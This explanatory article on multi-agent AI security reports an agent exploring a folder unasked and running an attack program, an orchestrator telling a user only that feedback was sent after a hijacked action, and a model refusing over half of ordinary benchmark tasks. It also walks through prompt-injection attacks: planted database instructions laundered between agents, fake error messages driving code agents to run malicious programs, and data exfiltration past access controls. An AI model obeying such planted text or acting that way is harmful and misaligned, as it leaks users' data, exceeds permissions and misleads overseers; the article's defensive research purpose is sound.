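# Security of multi-agent AI systems: shared trust, shared goals and attack surfaces

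## What multi-agent systems are and what it means for agents to share a trust domain

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on connected tasks and can affect one another. Most of these agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they cooperate by exchanging requests, documents, progress reports and permissions. Researchers in multi-agent security, a recent field within computer security, study what an outsider can make the group do and how far one agent's mistake can spread when the other agents accept what it sends.

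### How agents work, alone and in groups

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus software that runs it in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts using tools the software offers, such as a web browser or a database, then observes the outcome and plans again. The software turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query, and returns the results as text. The user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page therefore reach the model in the same form, which causes many of the security problems in this field.

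Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can affect each other through messages, structured software calls or a folder that they both read and write. Ten copies of one design, each with its own task and working text, count as ten agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, also defines them by interaction, not by the number of models. It excludes systems whose planning, criticising and checking steps all happen inside one participant.

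Developers split work among agents mostly because a single agent has limits. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that retrieves more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history when it looks up an order. A separate lookup agent can read that history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Splitting the work also lets several agents search different parts of a question at once, and it gives each agent fewer tools to choose from. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company may want to keep data separate between roles.

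In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company has also seen teams work for months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better prompting of a single agent did as well.

That may be part of why deliberately designed teams of agents were still rare outside programming in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues reached that view after consulting online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found organisations that had many agents but did not deliberately connect them. When firms did chain agents together, one agent typically passed a query to a specialist agent and took no further part. The report thanks ten people for these consultations and gives no percentages, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of exactly how common such teams were.

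In programming, by contrast, commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents working on one shared codebase produced a compiler that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000. In November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

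*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a multi-agent system can arise without anyone planning it, whenever agents share an environment. A count of designed teams therefore misses some systems. Reid and colleagues describe a workplace version, in which assistants acting for different employees use the same documents, calendars and codebases.

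### Common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, agents work in a fixed order, each completing its stage and handing the result to the next. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks whose agents play the roles in a company. In a variant called round robin, the agents take turns in a set order that repeats.

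A more flexible design uses a central orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among sub-agents and decides after each report which one to call next. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review that works this way. One sub-agent looks for security holes, others check test coverage, style and architecture, and the orchestrator merges their findings into a single review.

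When sub-agents have their own sub-agents, the system is a hierarchy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a hierarchy as a triple *M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*), where *A* is the set of agents, *H* is a tree showing which agent may call which, and *T* is the set of all the agents' tools. The user deals only with the agent at the root. Every other agent has exactly one parent and treats that parent as its user.

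In a peer network, no agent is in charge. Peers may debate an answer or divide up a list of jobs. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, agents in a team message each other directly and can share a task list. Agents can also coordinate through a shared store, with few or no direct messages. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a text-based fantasy game, each agent got its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

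The arrangement affects which agents hold authority and how far a bad message can spread. Baek and colleagues observe that an orchestrator is a convenient place to enforce rules, but an attacker who compromises it can influence many of the agents below it. In a pipeline, a wrong assumption at an early stage can affect every later stage. Real systems often mix these arrangements. Some also change which agents take part or how they connect while a task runs, which makes it harder to track what each agent is allowed to do.

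### An office system

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a small office system that has all the essential parts. An orchestrator takes requests from staff. A database agent can query job applicants' private records. A notification agent can send emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

A staff member asks the system to send a summary of all the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The orchestrator requests the complete applicant records from the database agent, which runs one query and returns the result. The orchestrator condenses the records to a few lines and passes the summary to the notification agent to send to Julie. The notification agent sends one Slack message and returns a confirmation.

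The system as a whole can both read the database and send messages, because the request requires both. This is true even though the design looks prudent, with one agent that can read the records but not send anything and another that can send messages but not open the database.

Several different things pass between agents in a system like this one:

- instructions, such as the request to message Julie;
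- data, here the applicant records and the summary;
- status reports, such as a confirmation that a message went out or an error from the database;
- permissions, when one agent lets another act with some of its access;
- shared state, meaning memory, files, databases or message boards that several agents read and write.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, result or status report to another. Handoffs often contain both instructions and data. For example, the orchestrator's message to the notification agent contains the order to send something and the text to send.

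Status reports deserve more suspicion than they usually get because they can redirect a system's work without looking like instructions. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them, such as progress updates and error messages. An orchestrator uses this metadata to help choose its next step. If a database agent reports that a query failed, for example, the orchestrator may try another approach. False entries in shared state, such as a common file, pose a different risk because they persist and can influence agents that start work long after the original exchange has ended.

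### What a trust domain is

A trust domain is a set of agents that accept one another's messages, identities or permissions without checking them again. The office system is one trust domain because the notification agent does not verify that a member of staff asked for the message or check where the summary's text came from.

The term "trust domain" has several meanings. In SPIFFE, a standard for giving software verifiable identities, it means the set of programs whose identity documents can be checked against the same cryptographic root keys. *LDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, widens the idea to a boundary within which agents recognise guarantees about identity, policy and transport. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses "single trust domain" for agents under unified control, as inside one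 company. *AgentKernel* (2026) defines three trust domains for a single agent: the untrusted inputs, the protected core where the model reasons, and the outputs, which should leave an audit trail.

These are not interchangeable. Two programs that satisfy SPIFFE's test can establish each other's identity, but one may still send the other a document full of false claims. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, treat the delivery of a message, the authority to approve an action and the check at the tool as separate boundaries. In one of their tests, a false claim passed the check at the tool because it carried a valid proof from a compromised signer. Ownership is another separate question, and Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

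In the glossary to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants that stance. Developers who put agents into one trust domain build them to trust one another, whether or not the agents are trustworthy.

Agents in one trust domain usually share a communication channel, some authority and a goal. Over that channel, a sub-agent treats its parent's message as a user's request, and the orchestrator treats the sub-agent's report as a true account of what happened. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry their own proofs, describes how a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

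Agents share authority in the sense that one agent can get another to use permissions the first lacks. The orchestrator in the office has no access to the applicant database, but it can make the database agent fetch every record by sending it one sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore consider both which agents an attacker can reach and what authority the attacker can use through them.

The database agent and the notification agent share a goal and have no rival interests to protect. Agents from separate organisations, as Ko and colleagues note, may put their owners' interests ahead of the collective goal. A common goal greatly reduces the need for bargaining, but it also removes one reason for agents to question each other. Hagag and colleagues point out that an agent with a narrow subtask cannot see the full objective, so a sub-agent is poorly placed to question the others anyway.

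### Four terms from computer security

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker's content can enter or influence it. If applicants fill in a web form and their answers go into the office database, the form is part of the attack surface, even though no applicant can message the agents directly.

In an indirect prompt injection, an agent follows an instruction hidden in content it reads. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The injection is indirect because the attacker plants the text where the agent will find it, whereas in a direct injection someone types it straight into the system.

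A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Triedman and colleagues credit the idea to Hardy (1988). For example, a customer-service agent might ask a payments agent, which is entitled to issue refunds, to refund $120 on an order. If a stranger with no claim on that order talked the customer-service agent into asking, the payments agent still sends the money under its own authority, and the stranger doesn't have to break into the payment system.

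Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. The office's database agent needs to read the table of applicants but not the payroll. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) applies the rule to delegation: a sub-agent should receive only the tools, data and contacts with other agents that its task needs, and should not inherit the full access of the agent that started it. Least privilege limits what a successful injection can reach, but it does not stop an injection from working.

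### Boundaries inside the system

A single agent's most important boundary is the one between itself and the outside world. The user's words count as instructions, while web pages, files and tool results should count only as data. Splitting the agent adds boundaries inside the system, and text that one agent receives as data can reach the next as instructions. In the office system, the orchestrator receives the applicant records as data, then puts a summary of them into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as its user's words. Inner boundaries can also give developers a place to inspect or isolate what passes between agents, as Baek and colleagues argue for pipelines. Unless someone builds that inspection, every handoff is another place where an agent can mistake content for a command, and the system can be insecure even if each agent is secure on its own.

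## Why securing each agent does not secure the system

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The paper attributes this to several factors. Agents hold different information, small disturbances can grow as they pass through a network, and attackers can exploit the shared state that agents use to coordinate. Much of the paper anticipates threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet seen in practice.

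Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system even when a single organisation configures and deploys them all. Their examples are mostly accidents. For instance, agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, and agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of catching them.

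Some evidence comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe. An adversary split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that doesn't. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. However, the adversary in that experiment chose which models to combine, while someone attacking a company's system has to work with the agents already in it.

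*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof based on a small example with three capabilities, where having the first two together unlocks a forbidden third. The office system fits this pattern because neither the database agent nor the notification agent can leak the applicants' records alone, but together they can. But the office wants a team that can read records and send messages, and the proof does not show whether an outsider can steer that team.

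Yang and colleagues also warn that a failure inside a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with there being several agents. To check, they suggest removing the link between the agents and running the attack again. If the failure persists unchanged, it came from one of the agents. If it becomes rarer or milder, the interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the combination created it. Some failures, such as collusion, have no single-agent version to compare with. The sharpest test of whether securing each agent secures the system would therefore be to give every agent a defence that has a guarantee for a single agent, then look for an attack that still works on the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this in October 2026.

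### How CaMeL protects one agent

The defence they chose is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes that proposal, which uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees content from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, without reading it.

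This arrangement has a gap because the quarantined model can still return a false answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace it with a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the attacker's text.

CaMeL closes the gap with ordinary software. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and applies the same labels to anything derived from that value. A policy can then require the user's approval before the agent emails an address that came from the notes. However, someone has to write and maintain these policies, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start approving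 everything.

Control-flow integrity, a term that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt from conventional software security, is the part of the guarantee that matters most for teams. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. The same definition applies to a whole system.

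Outside data can still affect what the agent does. A plan might tell it to book a meeting if Julie is free and to write to her if she isn't. An attacker who altered her calendar could then choose which one the agent does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach, because the user's instruction already allowed both branches. It would be a breach if text in the calendar added a third action.

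CaMeL gets this property without relying on the model to recognise an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for agents in general: treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and have separate software permit or refuse each action. Training a model to ignore injections makes them less likely to work, whereas in a CaMeL agent the plan stays the same even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads.

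### The office attack, step by step

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of the three office agents its own CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model. They left the policies empty, partly because the results would otherwise depend on which policies they chose. A failure of control-flow integrity is also enough by itself to show that CaMeL's full guarantee does not carry over to the team.

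They then planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address, and asked the orchestrator for the usual summary to Julie. The attack unfolded as follows:

1. The orchestrator's privileged model reads the request and writes a plan. It will get the records from the database agent, have its quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
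2. The database agent's privileged model reads the orchestrator's request and plans a single query. The planted text comes back with the results, but the program holds those results as a stored value that the privileged model never reads.
3. The records reach the orchestrator, again as a stored value. The quarantined model summarises them, and the planted instruction survives.
4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent.
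5. The notification agent's privileged model reads the entire request as its user's instruction, including the planted text. It plans a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outside address, and the agent sends both.

The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans they follow when the database is clean. The notification agent also followed the plan it had written from its user's instruction, as CaMeL requires. But its user was the orchestrator, and part of the orchestrator's instruction came from a stranger. Each agent had control-flow integrity, yet the system sent an email that no staff member had asked for.

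Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because one agent passed it to another. Trail of Bits used the same metaphor in July 2025 to explain its own demonstrations, in which agents laundered malicious data from other agents.

The failure also meets the strict test that Yang and colleagues propose. If a single CaMeL agent held all the tools, its privileged model would plan from the staff member's request alone, without reading the summary, so the planted text could not add an email to the plan.

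A single agent can still make a related mistake. In one attack that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse, text from an untrusted document or website entered the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which is meant to hold the user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. In a team of agents, outside text can gain this kind of trust during ordinary work, whenever an orchestrator writes a request around something another agent found.

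A rule against emailing any address outside the company would have stopped the office email, but a rule based on where the address came from probably would not have. By the fifth step, the address appeared to come from the notification agent's user.

### The proof

One successful attack could just mean that the office system is badly designed, so Peters-Gill and colleagues prove a general result about any hierarchy *M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*), with agents *A*, call tree *H* and tools *T*.

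The proof needs the agents to be reasonably flexible. This is the expressivity assumption, and it has two parts:

- (i) For any agent and any tool available to it, some instruction leads the agent to plan a call to that tool and return the result to its user.
- (ii) For any agent, any two tools *t*₁ and *t*₂ available to it, and any input *q*, some instruction leads the agent to plan the call *t*₁(*q*) and then a call to *t*₂ whose input depends on what *t*₁(*q*) returned. The two tools may be the same one, and a child agent counts as a tool.

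An example of the first kind of instruction is "Look up the applicants and tell me what you find", and an example of the second is "Look up the applicants and have the notification agent send what you find to Julie".

The claim is that a system with more than one agent does not have control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent in the system does.

To prove it, let *a* be an agent with access to such a tool, *t*. Since the tree has more than one agent, *a* has a neighbour *b* (a child or parent).

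**Case 1: *a* is the parent, so (*a*, *b*) ∈ *H*.** By (ii), with *t*₁ = *t* and *t*₂ = *b*, some instruction leads *a* to call *t* and then send *b* a request that depends on the result. Agent *b* reads that request as its user's instruction and plans from it, so *b*'s plan depends on untrusted data.

**Case 2: *b* is the parent, so (*b*, *a*) ∈ *H*.** By (i), some request *q* leads *a* to call *t* and return the result to *b*. By (ii), applied to *b* with *t*₁ = *t*₂ = *a*, some instruction leads *b* to send *a* the request *q* and then a second request that depends on the answer to *q*. That answer contains data from *t*, so *a* plans its second job from untrusted data.

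In the office attack, the tainted answer went on to a different child. In the proof, it goes back to the child it came from, so the result also covers systems with only two agents. If *a* and *b* are lower in the tree, (ii) lets each agent above them pass down the request that starts this exchange.

The assumption is hard to deny for a useful system, because an orchestrator that could never use one agent's findings in a request to another could do little to coordinate them. The assumption requires that the outside text itself can end up in the request. If the text only selects between requests that the orchestrator has already written, that is branch steering. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, a protocol called multi-CaMeL, targets this route by keeping untrusted values out of the instructions that a child's privileged model reads.

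The proof shows that in every system of this kind, some instruction breaks control-flow integrity. It does not establish how often users issue such an instruction, whether an attacker's text will survive a summary, or whether the model that eventually reads it will obey. It applies only to trees of agents, so peer networks and agents that work through shared files would need their own analysis.

### How often attacks succeed

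To measure the problem, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo. AgentDojo tests single agents using 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. The researchers divided the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The office workspace, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 attacks per model.

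Without attacks or CaMeL, the five models tested completed about 68% of the ordinary tasks on average, both as single agents and as teams, so dividing up the tools barely changed the tasks' difficulty. The table shows how adding CaMeL to each agent affected the teams. "Unprotected" teams rely only on the models' own resistance to injections.

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent | Ordinary tasks completed, unprotected | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent |
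|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 67.6% | 44.1% |

Protecting each agent individually stopped nearly all the attacks, even though the team as a whole had no security guarantee. The percentages correspond to about 610 successful attacks without CaMeL and nine with it, out of 4,745 in each condition. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for about 94% of the successful attacks without CaMeL and all nine with it.

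The low attack success rates for the other unprotected models may overstate their security. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist attacks designed specifically against it. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no injection present, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. This tendency to refuse may also have lowered its attack success rate.

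Some of the improvement may also come from teams getting less done. With CaMeL on each agent, GPT-4.1 completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as before. A CaMeL agent commits to a plan before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when a search turns up something unexpected. A run that fails early may never reach the handoff where an injection could take effect.

All nine remaining successes used boundary laundering, largely because CaMeL prevents tool results from changing the plan of the agent that receives them. The attacker's text can add an action only if it reaches another agent as part of an instruction. With the policies switched off, an attacker could also have changed a value inside an otherwise unchanged plan, such as Bob's address in the meeting notes, but none of the nine attacks succeeded that way.

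In one of the nine, the user asked the team to look at Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. The orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a plan that pasted the text of Dora's page into its request to the Slack agent. An instruction on the page led the Slack agent to send a link to someone else. The Slack agent mentioned the link when it reported back, but the orchestrator had already written its final answer as part of the plan, so it told the user only that the feedback had been sent.

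Protecting each agent individually also stopped an attack designed for teams. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends on hijacking the database agent. It failed in all five trials against a team of CaMeL agents, which still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five trials are very few, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in twenty. The better reason to expect it to fail is that planted text cannot add a query to a CaMeL agent's plan. The office attack did not need to hijack the database agent, because the staff member's own request made that agent fetch the records.

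### How much a rare failure matters

The 0.2% figure is the share of attacks on a fixed list that succeeded, but a real attacker can choose what to try. Someone who suspects that a company's orchestrator copies web pages into its requests can concentrate on that handoff. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security because attackers look for the other 1%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which mark trusted text or repeat the user's request, had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

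Those two defences try to influence how a model behaves, whereas CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not depend on the model resisting anything. The finding therefore has little bearing on attacks on one CaMeL agent, but it is much more relevant to the handoff. Once planted text has reached the notification agent's privileged model, and with no policy in force, only that model's judgement can prevent the attacker from using the tools.

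*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates from a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts. Even at a rate of 0.5%, someone making independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts.

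But the competitors had advantages that most attackers lack. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Someone who hides text in a job application usually can't see how the agents respond. They have to wait for an employee to make the right kind of request, and every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

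Peters-Gill and colleagues are right that protecting each agent does not protect the system, and 0.2% is probably too low an estimate for a determined attacker who can adapt. But their results also strongly support protecting agents individually, since doing so stopped more than 98% of the attacks that had worked in the benchmark. Teams with or without that protection are open to boundary laundering, but those without it are also open to simpler attacks on each agent.

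## How an attacker borrows one agent's authority through another

In the office attack, planted text travelled down the hierarchy, inside the orchestrator's request to the notification agent. An attacker's text can also travel up, inside the reports that sub-agents send back. If an orchestrator accepts a false report, it may call an agent that the user's task doesn't require. That agent may have much more power than the one that read the attacker's text.

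### From a web page to a running program

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to summarise a web page. The team has an orchestrator, a web agent that can read pages but do little else, and a code agent that can run programs on the user's computer. An attacker who controls the page could exploit the team like this:

1. The orchestrator asks the web agent to read the page.
2. The web agent finds text that looks like an error message, with a false explanation of why the page won't open.
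3. The web agent reports what it found, accurately.
4. The orchestrator takes the report as news about the task and asks the code agent to fix the supposed problem.
5. The code agent runs the attacker's program, because the orchestrator asked it to.

The web agent did its job honestly and stayed within its permissions. But its reports influence an orchestrator that can call the code agent, so the attacker can use the code agent's permissions too. This is a form of privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers that nobody meant to give them. Someone reviewing the web agent alone would probably rate it low-risk, since it can't change anything.

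It is also a confused deputy problem, with the code agent as the deputy. Triedman and colleagues apply the term more broadly to sub-agents, including those that only read and report. In this example, the attacker exploits the web agent's credibility and the code agent's permissions.

### Why false reports work

An orchestrator might act on an error message it found in a web page because it can mistake data for metadata. The page's contents are data, and a report that the page failed to load is metadata. Conventional software keeps the two apart. For example, a web server sends a browser a status code separately from the page's text, so someone who posts a comment on the page can't change the code. An orchestrator built on a language model usually gets both as text in one message, so an attacker who puts a convincing fake error in a page is in effect writing some of the system's metadata.

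The orchestrator can't simply ignore such reports, because web pages do move, queries fail and files are sometimes in the wrong format. A useful orchestrator responds by trying another approach, and Triedman and colleagues argue that their attack works because it exploits this adaptivity. An attacker who invents an obstacle can achieve more against an orchestrator that is better at working around obstacles.

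They define the attack using an action trace, which is a list of the steps taken during a run:

*A*₁(α) → *A*₂(β) → … → *A*ₙ(σ, *d*) → …

In this trace, *A*₁ is an agent, α is its action, and the output of each step helps determine the next. One of the actions, σ, involves an outside document, *d*. In a control-flow hijacking attack, the attacker replaces *d* with a document *d*′ that makes the rest of the trace follow the attacker's plan.

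A false report breaks control-flow integrity by changing the orchestrator's own plan, whereas boundary laundering in the office system changed a sub-agent's. A CaMeL orchestrator would resist this attack because its plan is already fixed when the report arrives.

### Tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested control-flow hijacking on five set-ups built with AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. They changed the default settings as little as possible. Three of the set-ups used AutoGen, which offers several ways to choose the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a ledger of the task's progress, Selector has an orchestrator but no ledger, and Round Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. The other two set-ups were the standard arrangements in Crew AI and MetaGPT.

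The researchers used four models from 2024, although only the two from OpenAI worked with Crew AI. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page. The attack counted as a success if the system then ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers ran each combination of three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request ten times, so each percentage for a single model in the table below comes from 60 runs.

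| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average given in the paper | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | not reported |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% | 0% |
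| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 45% to 64%, depending on the set-up. The true averages for AutoGen are probably higher, because the paper seems to have swapped them with those from another test, in which the attack came from a file on the user's computer. The percentages for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77% in AutoGen's three set-ups, while the averages given in the paper match the results of the other test.

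Three older templates for indirect prompt injection almost never worked. Asking directly for the malicious program didn't work well on the OpenAI models either. GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests and never ran the program in response to one, but the web page attack succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs. The Gemini models never refused a direct request and ran the program around 40% of the time.

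The attack also worked in other forms, though less reliably. When a single page contained both the false error and the program, the average success rate in AutoGen was around 20%. A screenshot of the malicious page, with no text for software to read, succeeded 27% to 36% of the time. In MetaGPT, the attack from a local file succeeded only about 3% of the time.

Many developers run agents in a container, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage a malicious program can do to the rest of the computer. But a container doesn't protect the information that the agents need for their work. The researchers tried to make a Crew AI system collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker, and succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a file or a web page. The attack generally worked better when the orchestrator used GPT-4o rather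 than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that a more capable orchestrator completes long attacks more reliably, as it does other long tasks.

A user asked one system to describe a harmless file that happened to be in the same folder as the researchers' attack files. After finishing the task, the system explored the folder without being asked, opened one of the attack files and ran the program inside.

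### What the experiment does and doesn't establish

Trail of Bits describes control-flow hijacking as a variant of prompt injection that targets the control flow of a multi-agent system. This seems more accurate than Triedman and colleagues' description of it as a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection, because in both attacks an agent treats outside text as a reason to do something its user didn't ask for.

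False errors differ from the older templates in wording as well as in what they target, so comparing the two doesn't settle the question. A false error may be more persuasive even to a single agent. The comparison with direct requests has a similar problem, because a model can recognise an openly malicious request more easily than a malicious step that looks like troubleshooting.

Yang and colleagues recommend a more informative test, in which a single agent holds all the tools and reads the same page. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show how much of the danger came from splitting the work among agents. It does show that popular frameworks were very vulnerable near their default form, and that a model's refusal of direct requests was a poor predictor of what a team of agents using it would do. In some runs, other agents completed the attack after one had refused.

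The models are also about two years old, and newer ones often resist injections better. In the benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all the attacks, even in unprotected teams. That benchmark used a fixed list of different attacks, so it doesn't show how current models would respond to a well-designed false error. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that the 2024 success rates still apply.

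### Leaking private data despite access controls

Naik and colleagues tested their attack, OMNI-LEAK, on slightly newer models and against a common business safeguard. Their system has the same three kinds of agent as the office system. Its database has a public table and a private one that contains employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent can use the private table only when the user has permission to see it. For anyone else, the agent can't retrieve the private data or even find out that it exists.

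An attacker without permission can't get the private numbers by asking for them, however the request is worded, so the attacker puts an instruction in the public table and waits for someone with permission to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. If looking up the answer brings back the planted text, the database agent may fetch the private numbers and include them in its report, along with the attacker's instruction to send them on. The orchestrator may then ask the notification agent to email the numbers to the attacker.

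The access controls work as designed throughout. They confirm that the current user may see the private table, but they don't check whether the user wanted the data or where it goes next. One injection can therefore affect all three agents, even though the attacker's text enters through only one.

The researchers tested five models from 2025. They wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. The table gives the share of runs that leaked the data to the attacker's address. The ranges reflect the different database sizes.

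| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 1 in 17 | 1 in 14 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 23 | 1 in 34 to 1 in 56 |
| o4-mini | one leak in 1,500 runs | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none |

Keeping the layout secret helped, but not by much. Nor did a larger database consistently make the attack harder.

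Rates like these can be dangerous in a system that many people use. Naik and colleagues calculate that at 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could suffer a leak within five days. This assumes that everyone has access to the private table and asks one question a day that brings up the planted text. The chance of at least one leak in five days is then about 63%. In most companies far fewer people would have that access, so a leak would probably take longer.

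The attack can also leave signs that something is wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 92% to 100% of ordinary questions correctly when the database was clean, but only 62% to 78% when it contained an attack. An employee who gets a strange answer might report it, but the email may already have been sent by then.

### When a strong model depends on a weaker one

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main test and often identified the planted text as suspicious. But when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6 runs leaked data. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's reports paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Sonnet 4 never received the wording it might have identified as suspicious.

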